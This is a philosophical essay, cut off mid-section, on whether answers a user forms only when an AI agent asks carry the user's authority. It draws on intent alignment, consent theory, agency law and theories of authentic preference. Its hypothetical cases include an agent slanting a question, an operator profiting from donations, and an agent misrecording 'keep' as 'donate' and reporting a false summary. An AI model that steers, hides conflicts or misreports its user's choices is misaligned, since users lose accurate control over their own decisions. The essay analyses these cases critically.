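# Whether intentions formed in response to an AI's questions carry the principal's authority

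## What happens when an AI asks and the person has no answer yet

AI agents are programs, built on language models, that carry out a task for someone over many steps, such as searching files, writing messages and making purchases. The person who assigns the task rarely spells out everything the agent will need to decide. The agent can fill some of the gaps by looking things up. Others are, in the words of Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle", and the agent must guess or ask. Anthropic trains its Claude models to pause in such cases rather than assume. On complex tasks, its coding agent now stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

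Asking works well when the person has the answer. Often the person has none until the question arrives.

Suppose Maria has inherited her father's books and tells an AI agent to "deal with" them. The agent asks whether she wants to sell, donate or keep them. She has never considered this, so she thinks for a moment and types "donate".

Maria is the AI's principal, the person on whose behalf it acts and whose wishes it should follow. The term comes from law, where the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. AI developers have borrowed the term. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its models' conduct, applies it to those whose instructions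 Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Principals can include companies, and one model can have several at once. Maria's case is simpler, since she alone is deciding about her own property.

Her "donate" is a constructed answer. She formed it in response to the question rather than reporting something she already wanted or intended. Does it permit the agent to give the books away, as an earlier intention would have?

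### Trying to do what the principal wants

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, who ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, called an AI A aligned with an operator H (its principal) when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Researchers call this property intent alignment, a more specific name that Christiano used in a later interview with Daniel Filan.

Alignment in this sense describes what an assistant is trying to do, not its knowledge or skill, so an assistant who misunderstands an instruction or overlooks a bad side effect can still be aligned. In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Philosophers would distinguish two readings of the question of whether A is trying to do what H wants. On the de re reading ("about the thing"), the question concerns the particular thing H wants, which is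 oranges, and A is not trying to get those. On the de dicto reading ("about what is said"), A is trying to do whatever H wants and is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the de dicto reading, so A counts as aligned.

The definition also covers questions. An aligned AI tries to ask about H's preferences when H would want it to, so it decides whether to ask about apples and oranges by estimating how much the decision matters to H, how confident it is in its current guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong too, for instance by not asking when H would have welcomed a question.

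In the fruit example, H prefers oranges all along. Suppose instead that H has never thought about fruit and has no preference until A asks. The de re reading then has no particular thing to refer to. The de dicto reading still gives A an aim, but nothing yet fits the description. A's question helps to create the preference, whereas in the original example it would have uncovered one H already had. Christiano's clause covers whether and when to ask, but not how asking may affect the answer.

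Christiano's post leaves this question open. He describes "what H wants" as even more problematic than "trying". He says that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem, and that without more clarity nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what H wants.

### Unstated answers and unformed ones

A person may leave a detail open for several reasons. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and sorted the designs by what each assumes about the user. Some designs assume that any reasonable choice will satisfy the user. Others assume that the user has a specific answer but has not conveyed it. For example, a parent may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and still be unable to state the criteria to a monitoring system. In the case the paper calls indeterminate, the user has no answer yet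 but is not indifferent. They would accept some alternatives and reject others, and would form the missing condition in the process. The paper's example is a designer who arranges sketches on a canvas to discover what they want.

A follow-up question can look the same whether it recovers an unstated answer or helps the person form a new one. Ram and colleagues coded the assumptions behind designs because readers cannot determine users' states of mind from a paper about a system. Maria's agent has much the same problem, since it cannot tell from the words "deal with my late father's books" whether she has a plan for them.

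Much technical work on clarifying questions starts with a person who has an answer but hasn't stated it. In one experiment in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent must choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that can deliver within a time limit the person has not mentioned. The limit already exists, and the agent can find it by searching documents or asking. Similarly, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) treats a good question as one that reduces the agent's uncertainty about a "latent user goal".

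Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, object that this often gets people wrong. Ask someone who wants "a unique tone" for an essay which tone they want, and they may have nothing to tell you. When the researchers prompted a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to help simulated users discover their intents, it mostly asked clarifying questions that those users could not answer. On a drawing task its score for intents discovered fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. Showing people drafts and options works better, and Kim and colleagues train models to do so using this account of how an intent grows:

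$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cup S_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the set of requirements the user has formed by turn $t$ of the conversation. $S_t$ is the set of more specific requirements that the user has not formed but could adopt, and that the assistant's reply at that turn asks about or shows in an example. So a user who has decided on "a poem about a pet" comes to want a cat in it only if the assistant brings up cats.

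Even this is a model of discovery, because each simulated user starts with a hidden tree of intents and the assistant can only bring out what the user was already disposed towards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may lack any initial direction and construct their intents entirely in the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

Perhaps Maria dislikes clutter and loves the town library, and would have chosen donation however the question was put. If so, there is a decent case that the agent brought out a disposition she already had. But she might have typed "keep" if that option had come first. In that case she had no single disposition for the agent to bring out, only a readiness to answer differently depending on how the question was put.

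Psychologists have long found that people often form their preferences while being asked about them, and that two methods of asking that should be equivalent can produce opposite rankings of the same options. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews the evidence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) applies this finding to AI, arguing that eliciting a preference influences how it forms.

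### Evidence and permission

An answer to an agent's question can serve two purposes. Answers that people form only when asked cause problems mainly because discussions of AI tend not to distinguish between these purposes.

It can serve as evidence of what the person wants. Much of machine learning treats human choices purely in this way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, who criticise the approach, set out its most common model of choice, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

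$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability that a person makes choice $c$ rises with its expected utility to them, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they pick what is better for them. With $\beta = 1$, an option that is one unit better than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. An AI uses the model in reverse, inferring the utilities from the choice it observes. It therefore treats Maria's "donate" as slightly unreliable evidence of utilities she already had. If Maria had no ranking of selling, donating and keeping before the agent asked, there is no earlier $U$ for it to infer.

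An answer can also give permission, which philosophers study as consent. Dougherty (2021) explains in *Consent* that permissive consent releases other people from duties. Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that valid consent cancels a duty owed to the person who consents, so that, other things being equal, acting as agreed no longer wrongs that person. The books belong to Maria, so giving them away without her permission would wrong her. Her answer, "donate", removes that obstacle if it is valid consent. An answer's authority is this power to make it permissible for the AI to act on it, and is distinct from the answer's value as evidence.

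Evidence of what a person wants can exist without their consent, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose Maria's sister tells the agent that Maria has always wanted the books to go to a library. This is excellent evidence, because the sister is truthful and knows Maria well, but she cannot give away Maria's property by reporting what Maria wants. The case is harder if the agent finds the same wish in Maria's diary. Dougherty notes a dispute over whether consent needs outward behaviour or whether a mental attitude is enough, though even on the second view, wanting something done is not obviously the same as consenting to it. People can also consent on a whim, or when they are tired and want the conversation to end. A choice made on a whim can still be the person's decision, even though it is weak evidence of what they care about.

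*Claude's Constitution* asks the model to work out a principal's immediate desires, final goals and unspoken standards, which are matters of evidence, and separately to respect the user's right to decide things within the user's own life and purview. The legal test for an agent's actual authority combines the two. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, the agent must reasonably believe, when acting, that the principal wishes the agent to act, based on what the principal has manifested. Because the test looks to the time of acting, a wish that the principal formed a minute ago, in reply to the agent's own question, appears to meet it as well as an old one. But the Restatement is about legal consequences between persons, and it does not follow that an AI acting on such a wish treats its principal properly.

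An answer that a person constructs when asked is not an accurate report of what they wanted before. If Maria decides to donate the books only when the agent asks about them, a note saying "Maria already wanted the books donated when she gave the instruction" would be false. Her answer may still be good evidence of what she wants now, and perhaps of what she will want next week.

An answer may still give permission even if it doesn't report an earlier wish. Suppose a nurse asks a patient whether a student may watch the examination, and the patient, who has never thought about it, says yes. It would be odd to send the student away because the patient had no earlier wish. But for consent to count, the person must be adequately informed, free and competent, and philosophers disagree about what each of these requires. A question that helps to produce its own answer might interfere with one of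 these conditions.

The difficulty, then, goes in steps:

1. Before the agent asked, there was no fact about whether Maria wanted the books sold, donated or kept.
2. After she answered, there was one: she wanted them donated.
3. The agent, by asking as it did, helped to cause her to want this.
4. When the agent donates the books it does what she wants, and it had a hand in making that the thing she wants.

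The third step is easy to underrate because every question helps cause its answer. If the agent asks for Maria's date of birth, the question causes her to type the date but doesn't affect when she was born. When the agent asks about the books, the question affects both what she types and the want it expresses.

The second step may also be too strong. Ram and colleagues follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in separating desires, which a person weighs against one another, from intentions, which settle what the person will do and are not easily reconsidered. A person who says "Donate, I suppose" may be expressing only a desire. The systems they review almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm commitment, and an agent built the same way would book the van in either case.

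### Four versions of Maria's conversation

An agent can ask a question and handle the reply in quite different ways and still produce the same result. In each version below, Maria has never considered what to do with the books, the agent logs "donate", and a charity collects the books on Friday. Someone reading only the log probably couldn't tell which conversation had taken place, since Ram and colleagues found that systems seldom trace a jointly produced intent back to what the user and the system each contributed.

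1. The agent asks a neutral question. It lists selling, donating and keeping in random order, describes each in equally plain words, and adds that Maria can reply with something else entirely. She thinks about it and types "donate".

2. The agent's wording and order favour donation. It writes that many families like to see a parent's books go to new readers, and asks whether it should arrange a donation or whether she would rather sell or keep them. She types "donate". Had it begun with keeping, and with a remark about memories, she would have typed "keep".

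3. The agent shows a menu with three buttons, for selling, donating and keeping, and no space to type. Maria's father was a schoolteacher. If anyone had suggested inviting former pupils to choose a book each, she would have liked that better than anything on the menu. Nobody suggests it, it does not occur to her, and she presses "donate".

4. The agent asks the neutral question and Maria types "keep". Through an error the agent records "donate", and its summary the next morning reads: "You decided to donate the books. I have found a charity that can collect them on Friday." Maria does not notice the mistake. She replies that this is right, and that somebody ought to get some use out of them.

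## The view that the person's endorsement is enough

Maria ends up accepting "donate" in all four conversations, even the one in which she typed "keep". On the simplest account of when an answer permits an AI to act, her acceptance is nearly all that matters. The answer has authority because she gives it and stands by it, whether or not she wanted the same thing a minute earlier. The exceptions are cases in which something went badly wrong when she gave the answer, such as a threat or a lie.

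### Permission as an act

A patient who agrees on the spot to let a student watch an examination gives permission by saying "yes", much as a person resigns by saying "I resign". The patient is not reporting an earlier wish. Similarly, someone who promises to feed a friend's cat has to feed it, even if they had never thought of doing so until the friend asked.

Philosophers call the abilities behind such acts normative powers, which Ruth Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, describes as capacities to create reasons "by our willing or say-so". Liberman (2020) quotes David Owens's formula that a person changes what someone is obliged to do by "intentionally communicating the intention of hereby so doing". Maria can say "I hereby permit you to donate the books", but "I hereby want the books donated" makes no sense, because people don't come to want things by declaring that they do. If her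 answer is a permission, it isn't false or empty just because she didn't already want the books donated.

A person giving permission need not even care whether anyone uses it. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) notes that someone may let a friend use their car to strengthen the friendship, with no interest in whether the friend ever drives it. In another of Renzo's cases, a father watching a security camera sees his estranged son about to take money from his car. He can't reach his son, so at that moment he consents in his own mind so that his son won't become a thief. Renzo admits that not everyone will accept this as consent, since many philosophers think a person must communicate consent or at least try to. But on either view, the permission begins when the person forms or communicates it, and doesn't depend on what they wanted beforehand.

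Some philosophers doubt that people have such powers by nature. Murphy (2025) argues against natural normative powers in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, and *Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) concedes that philosophers dispute whether any moral principle could support them. *Normative powers without conventions* defends the opposite position, that communicating the right sort of intention is enough even without a social practice. The dispute matters less for Maria because, even if the power to consent rests on a convention, people routinely use that convention to permit things they have only just considered. A sceptic could still ask whether typing a word to a program belongs to the same practice as saying it to a neighbour, though people already sign contracts by clicking a button.

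### Sovereignty and nonalienation

David Enoch (2020) argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that people have the power to consent because an autonomous life, one that a person shapes for themselves, is valuable. If a woman's consent made no difference to what others may do with her belongings, she would not really own them.

Enoch distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter when they have the last word on it, and nonalienation when their own values or deep commitments determine the outcome. A state that coerces people on the basis of principles they reject violates their nonalienation, while a paternalist violates their sovereignty, even if the paternalist understands their values perfectly.

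Nonalienation and sovereignty can diverge. Enoch imagines a woman with a deep commitment to sexual modesty who is having a drink with a man, finds that she wants to have sex with him, and takes the initiative. If he goes along with it, he perhaps offends against her nonalienation, but certainly not against her sovereignty. If he declines only because sex would be out of line with her deep commitments, he may offend against her sovereignty.

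Maria's agent could face the same split between what fits her commitments and what she decides. It might read in her diary that she has always thought books belong in libraries, and send her father's books to one without asking her. That would fit her commitments, but she would have had no say in it. Or she might type "sell" in a bad mood, against everything in the diary. If the agent then sold the books, the decision would still have been hers.

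The value of sovereignty supports the endorsement view. Sovereignty concerns who decides, and a person can decide a matter without having held any earlier intention about it. Enoch describes sovereignty as close to identical with the power to change what others may do by consenting. Constructed answers give a further reason to rely on sovereignty, because nonalienation has something to protect only where a person has a deep commitment that bears on the matter. If Maria's commitments favour donating no more than selling, both options fit them equally well, and the only autonomy value still at stake is whether she was the one who decided.

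Enoch doesn't think endorsement is always enough. In his account, nonalienation also helps to explain why consent has force, and consent loses much of that force when injustice has shaped the preferences behind it, as it can with adaptive preferences. He left the question of how much protection sovereignty gives by itself to later work. Anyone who holds that endorsement is enough has to rely more on sovereignty than he does.

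### Choices that reasons leave open

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) offers a way to answer a critic who accepts that Maria is entitled to decide but thinks her decision is as arbitrary as a coin toss.

In a hard choice, as Chang uses the term, one option is better in some respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. In her simplest example, someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and judges that neither is tastier. To test whether the two are equally tasty, Chang proposes adding whipped cream to the pie. The plain pie is A, the pie with cream is A+, and the sorbet is B.

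1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, B could stand in for A in step 2, and A+ would be better than B. That contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equally good.

Chang concludes that the desserts stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. Ignorance can't explain the result, because the taster knows how each dessert tastes to them. Other philosophers say that such options are incomparable, or that it is indeterminate which is better.

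Maria could sell the books for some money or donate them so that people will read them. Suppose she can't rank the two options, and then a dealer raises the offer by $50. If she welcomes the extra money but still can't rank them, selling and donating are probably on a par for her.

Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from something other than the person's will, from will-based reasons, which come from the person's own act of commitment. The dealer's money and the library's readers are sources of given reasons. When the given reasons are on a par, a person can create a new reason to choose one option by putting themselves behind some feature of it. Maria might put herself behind the thought of strangers reading her father's books, and she would then have most reason to donate them. This doesn't require an earlier want, because on Chang's account a commitment need not depend on anything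 in the person's past.

Maria typed her answer after a few seconds' thought, but that does not prevent it from being a commitment. The model case in Chang (2013), *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, is a film bachelor who realises "in a flash" that he has found the right woman. People can also commit without consciously deciding to. The choice need not be as momentous as a marriage or a career, because Chang counts hairstyles, desserts and toaster ovens among the possible hard choices.

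Drifting is a more serious problem. A person drifts when they choose intentionally without putting themselves behind anything about the option, as a student might by enrolling in law school because it is the easiest option. Maria may have typed "donate" because she loved the idea, or because she wanted to dismiss the question. Many quick replies to software are probably of the second kind, and the agent receives the same word either way. Chang regards drifting as a rational response to a hard choice, but it creates no new reason. Her account therefore fits only some answers given in seconds.

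Does an answer that Maria drifted into lack authority? It would be hard to defend a rule under which it did.

 

Chang distinguishes promises from inner commitments, and notes that a man who sincerely promises to meet someone for lunch is bound by the promise even without any inner commitment to her. Consent presumably works the same way. If Maria drifted into "donate", or flipped a coin and typed the result, the agent may still give the books away. Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that the merits of the options in a hard choice never justify flipping a coin. Even if that is right, it would be odd to conclude that the charity must return the books. Commitment explains how an answer can give an AI something new to serve, but the AI can have permission without it.

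Chang's account gives a reason to ask even when there is no earlier answer to uncover. She wants machines to recognise when a choice is hard and bring in the person whose choice it is. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she argues that a machine may predict how someone would commit, but its values will diverge from that person's unless they actually commit. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, is less hopeful about current designs, arguing that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options, and that keeping a human in the loop is not enough to solve this in many settings.

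### Maria's neutral conversation under the law of agency

Courts have long had to decide when one person's word authorises another to act, but their rules do not apply directly to software. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI system cannot be an agent in the legal sense, since it cannot form agreements, hold property or bear liability. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, instead treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Read this way, agency law gives considerable support to the endorsement view.

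Telling the agent to "deal with" the books makes Maria a principal under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, but it probably doesn't authorise a donation. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, limits the agent to what her words designate or imply, plus whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) gives the example of an assistant who is asked for a cup of coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the employer's account. Giving away a dead father's library because Maria said to "deal with" it stretches the instruction in a similar way. Listing the books or finding out what they are worth would be safer.

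In the casebook's next example, which is closer to what an AI might do, the assistant reads in a trade magazine that bike shop owners typically want their assistants to fetch coffee, and charges a $5 cup to the employer. The assistant probably lacks authority here too, because the belief that the employer wanted coffee came from the magazine and not from anything the employer said or did. An AI that donated Maria's books because most heirs donate theirs would be in the same position, even if its statistics were good.

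Her answer changes this, because under section 2.01 a new wish counts as much as an old one. Strictly, she need not have the wish, as long as the agent reasonably believes from what she has said or done that she does. The authority covers booking a van and giving the charity her address, which are incidental to donating books, but not donating the bookcases as well.

The agent's authority can also end before Friday. Maria can revoke it by telling the agent, and under section 3.09 it ends if the agent should conclude from the circumstances that she would no longer assent. If she writes on Wednesday that she has been up all night reading her father's notes in the margins, the agent ought to check with her before the van comes. This rule is especially sensible for constructed answers because, on Chang's account, a person can undo a commitment immediately after making it.

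Ratification goes further. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, lets a principal affirm an act after the event, with the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. DeMott, who served as the Restatement's Reporter, describes this in *Ratification* as a unilateral expression of assent. So if the agent had given the books away without asking, and Maria had found out and approved, the donation would count in law as authorised, even though she had neither wanted it nor assented to it beforehand.

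Ratification supports this view less than it appears to. The doctrine settles who is legally bound by what. Someone who takes a car without asking has wronged its owner, even if the owner later says it was fine, and saying so seems closer to forgiveness than to permission. The doctrine shows that assent can have legal effect even if the person had no earlier want, but not that an AI may act first and get approval afterwards.

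Courts also require the person who ratifies to know what happened. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a conscious decision to approve with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* quotes a California court as saying that ratification is "essentially a matter of assent" and so cannot bind a principal who does not know the material facts.

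### When the agent prompted the answer

None of these rules disqualifies an answer because the agent asked the question. Such a rule would hardly be workable, since brokers and lawyers routinely ask clients what they want. The law deals with an agent's influence mainly through the agent's duties.

Under section 2.02, a reasonable reading of the principal's reply takes account of the circumstances the agent knows about and of the agent's fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty that comes with a position of trust. An agent that knows it slanted a question therefore has less reason to take the answer at face value. Agents must also keep their principals informed of relevant facts.

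The duties become stricter when the agent has something to gain. Suppose the company that runs Maria's agent earns a fee for each collection it arranges for the charity. Steering her towards donation for the sake of the fee would be disloyal. Her consent can excuse the conduct under section 8.06, but only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her, and disclosed the material facts that it knew, or should have known, would reasonably affect her judgment. She may tell the agent that she doesn't want to hear them. According to Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine*, full disclosure followed by "knowing and uncoerced assent" in effect cleanses a disloyal act.

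Conflicts like this are a current concern for AI. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes the loyalty of AI agents as structurally divided, because trainers, hosts and providers all shape a system's behaviour before the user types anything. Desai and Riedl find that computer science's theory of agents lacks duties of loyalty and rules on conflicts of interest, and argue that developers should make them part of alignment. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for disloyal agents, may not work on systems that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly.

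Undue influence covers some cases in which nobody lied or hid a fee. In American contract law it means unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the other party, or whom the other party has good reason to trust with their welfare. An agreement obtained this way is voidable, so it stands unless the victim chooses to undo it. The remedy suits a view built on sovereignty because the victim makes the final decision. It would not help Maria much, because one sentence about what many families like is mild compared with the pressure, haste and isolation that courts usually look for, and other people might already have the books by the time she objected.

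### Threats, lies and ignorance

The main objection to the endorsement view is that words of consent often fail to give permission. In Enoch's example, a robber threatens a man, who hands over his wallet, even enthusiastically, but the wallet does not become the robber's. Consent also fails when someone obtains it by deceit, or from a person who has no idea what they are agreeing to. If acceptance were all that mattered, consent in these cases would seem to be valid.

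Defenders can reply that threats and lies invalidate particular acts of consent without showing that valid consent requires an earlier want. If the robber's victim had been meaning for weeks to give his wallet to a stranger, the robbery would still be a robbery. Without the threat, his gift would be valid even if he made it on a sudden impulse. The difference between the two cases is due to the threat, and the earlier want has no effect in either.

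This reply depends on a list of things that defeat consent, such as threats and tricks, and that list needs a justification. If the only explanation were that the resulting choice is not truly the person's own, the endorsement view would already contain a theory of authentic wants.

Anyone can identify threats and lies by what the other party did, without examining the victim's deeper values. It may not matter who made the threat or told the lie, either. Enoch describes a woman who gives up music for philosophy because someone lied to her about her prospects as a musician, and who then lets another person take her instruments. He thinks her consent may lack its full force even if the person taking them had no part in the lie.

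Ignorance is harder to deal with, because everyone who consents is ignorant of something. The legal test of material facts helps by limiting the relevant facts to those that would reasonably affect Maria's judgment. What would affect her judgment depends on what she cares about, but the word "reasonably" lets a court rely on what people in her position usually care about. This standard is rough, and it still doesn't explain which wants are really hers.

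Slanted questions cause the most trouble for this view, because every question has some order and tone. A defender could add manipulation to the list and define it by conduct, as choosing words in order to produce a particular answer. That rule is workable, but it allows the same words when a careless designer wrote them, and they affect Maria just as much. Defining manipulation by its effect would cover the careless designer too. But if an answer is void whenever different wording would have changed it, much ordinary consent is void as well. Even Maria's reply to the neutral question might be void, since she might have typed "keep" if the random order had put it first. A defender would need some account of what makes an answer the person's own in order to separate the influences that invalidate it from those that don't.

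So without a theory of authentic wants, the list can cover threats, lies, hidden facts and deliberate steering, but not accidental steering. A defender may accept this and say that people's choices have always depended on how someone happened to phrase the question. That position is consistent, but it leaves Maria with little protection from a well-meaning agent that asks its questions badly.

### The verdict on the four conversations

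When the agent asks neutrally, Maria's answer, "donate", permits it to give the books away, because she made the final decision and nothing on the list invalidates that decision.

Her answer to the slanted question still counts if many families really do like to pass books on, nobody profits from the donation, and the wording was an accident. In that case, the agent asked badly but does not wrong her by donating. Her permission is invalid if the remark about families is false, the company takes an undisclosed fee, or its designers chose the words to produce donations.

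Enoch's remarks on choosing from a poor set of options are useful for the case of the three buttons. He suggests that consent is often consent to one thing rather than another. A would-be composer who takes up philosophy instead of law, because composing is beyond her, has chosen philosophy over law. She hasn't agreed to go without a career in music, and if someone had taken that option from her, her choice would not excuse them. Maria likewise agrees to donate the books rather than sell or keep them, so the agent may donate them. But she can still complain that it gave her no space to type anything else, and her pressing a button doesn't weaken that complaint.

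The false record is the only case in which a simple appeal to endorsement fails. Maria approves of the donation and gives a reason for it, but she does so believing, as the agent told her, that she had already decided to donate. A defender therefore can't treat her reply as a new constructed answer, as good as any other. She had in fact typed "keep", which is a material fact that the agent should know because the word is in its transcript. By the standard that courts apply to ratification, her approval doesn't count until she knows that fact. The agent has to correct the record and ask again, and if she still says "donate", it can send the van.

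## The view that the answer must be authentically the person's own

A defender of the endorsement view can explain why a threat or a lie spoils Maria's consent, but has trouble explaining why an accidentally slanted question might. Theories of authenticity offer an explanation, because they hold that an influence spoils a choice when it leaves the person with a want that isn't really theirs. Whether a want is the person's own depends on how it fits with their other attitudes at the time, according to structural theories, or on how it arose, according to historical theories.

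Philosophers developed both kinds of theory to explain free will and personal autonomy, so applying them to consent takes an extra step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out that Harry Frankfurt's account, the starting point for most of this work, was explicitly about freedom of the will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes a link to permission in Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin's view that a decision deserves protection from paternalistic interference when it grows out of the person's own values and commitments. If they are right, an AI has more reason to respect Maria's "donate" when it expresses her own values than when she typed it against her better judgment.

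### Wanting to want

Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. For example, to understand addicts better, a doctor who treats them might want to feel their craving without wanting to act on it. Someone who wants a particular desire to move them to act has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. He regarded having such volitions as essential to being a person, as Rostbøll explains in *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004).

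Frankfurt illustrated the theory with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug, the force that moves him is in some sense not his own. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving. He would take the drug whether or not he approved of wanting it, but Frankfurt holds that he takes it of his own free will because he does approve.

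Maria may have typed "donate" because she liked the thought of strangers reading the books, or because she wanted the agent to stop asking. If she answered out of impatience, and would hate to choose what happens to her father's library for that reason, she very mildly resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who takes the drug because of a desire he does not want to act on. But if she answered because she liked the thought of new readers, and was happy to choose for that reason, her answer meets Frankfurt's conditions, even though she formed the want only five seconds earlier.

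She does not have to deliberate about her desires either. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, describes accepting one's own desires as the default condition, so effortless that people generally don't notice it. Higher-order responses need not be especially thoughtful, and people can form them "on the run and without full awareness". He also thinks people take responsibility for their characters by identifying with some of their attitudes, whether or not they caused themselves to have them. He even allows that blind chance might produce the harmony between desires that makes a will free.

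### What gives the higher desire its authority?

A second-order volition is still a desire. If Maria's desire to donate is hers because she wants it to move her, what makes this second desire hers? She might have picked it up anywhere, including from the agent. If a third-order desire makes it hers, the same question arises about that desire, and so on. If the series never ends, nothing makes the original desire hers. If it ends at a desire she has not endorsed, her ownership of all the desires below it depends on one that is not hers by the same standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this last difficulty the ab initio problem.

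Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* quotes a related objection that Gary Watson made in 1975: "What gives these volitions any special relation to 'oneself'?" Stopping the regress would not explain why a desire should represent Maria just because it is about another desire. She could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires prevails as the wanton addict is to which of his cravings does.

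Frankfurt originally replied that a person can end the series by decisively committing to a desire. Watson found this arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to consider the next question. He preferred to locate a person's point of view in their judgments about which actions are most worth doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*. That would help Maria if she judged that donating was best, but it would help less if selling and donating were on a par for her, because she would then have no such judgment to express.

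Frankfurt later conceded that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and explained it by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone adding up a column of figures could keep checking the sum forever. Stopping is not arbitrary if they are confident that further accurate checks would only confirm the total. A commitment is decisive when the person makes it without reservation in this way. But people can make decisions they don't identify with, a point Rostbøll credits to Michael Bratman, so a decision alone could not fully explain identification.

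In "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt therefore replaced decision with satisfaction. A person is satisfied with a desire when they have no interest in changing their own condition. Satisfaction is not a further desire or judgment, so there is nothing for a higher-order desire to endorse, and the regress stops. If Maria types "donate", feels no urge to reconsider and moves on, she may well be satisfied.

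Rostbøll objects that this kind of satisfaction is close to the condition of the wanton, who also leaves his desires as they are. Frankfurt answers that the person's lack of interest in change must come from understanding and evaluating their own state. But evaluating one's state seems to require taking a view of it, which brings higher-order attitudes back in. Rostbøll concludes that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied. The willing addict, for example, might approve of his craving only because he cannot resist it.

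This objection matters a good deal for AI agents because an agent that steers people skilfully will leave them satisfied, with no sense that anything needs changing. On a purely structural test, their answers would look as authentic as those of people nobody had steered.

### The obedient wife

Marilyn Friedman (1986) described a case, retold in Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), in which the higher-order desire seems to be the wrong one to trust. A woman has been brought up to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also has a strong higher-order desire not to have such disobedient desires. On the hierarchical theory, she governs herself by overriding her reluctance. Friedman thinks that in such cases a person may be more autonomous if she acts on the lower-order desire and tries to revise the higher-order one.

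A milder version could arise with the books. Suppose Maria's mother taught her that it is weak to be sentimental about objects. When the agent asks, Maria wants to keep the books, feels ashamed of wanting to, and types "donate". Her higher-order desire is to donate them, but her desire to keep them may be more truly hers. The agent cannot detect any of this from her answer.

Friedman proposed that a person's desires of every order should fit together, with none taking priority. On this view, the wife's ideal of obedience doesn't automatically prevail. But the theory also becomes less decisive, because Maria's shame and her attachment plainly don't fit together, and she still has to decide what to do with the books.

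Another response is to blame the wife's upbringing. Christman replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories like his set stringent conditions for authentic endorsement, and that people whose circumstances effectively prevent reflection may not meet them. It is natural to say this about the wife, but doing so abandons the purely structural theory, because her present desires no longer settle the matter.

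Dworkin had already taken this step in 1976, when he argued that identifying with a desire is not enough if other people have influenced the identification so decisively "that we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*). He called the extra condition procedural independence. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he kept it but no longer required people to identify with their desires, only to be able to reflect on them and accept or try to change them. Procedural independence distinguishes influences that subvert a person's reflection from those that improve it. Maria needs this distinction, but Dworkin's 1976 wording relies on whether we would call the choice someone's own, which is what a theory of authenticity has to explain.

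### Two professors with the same values

Alfred Mele's best-known case, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), isolates the role of a person's history. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it, and she developed her values herself. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more to her than philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to work more and hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann. A team of brainwashers then erases Beth's competing values and gives her Ann's, without either woman knowing. Beth is now eager to work and, on reflection, fully approves of her eagerness.

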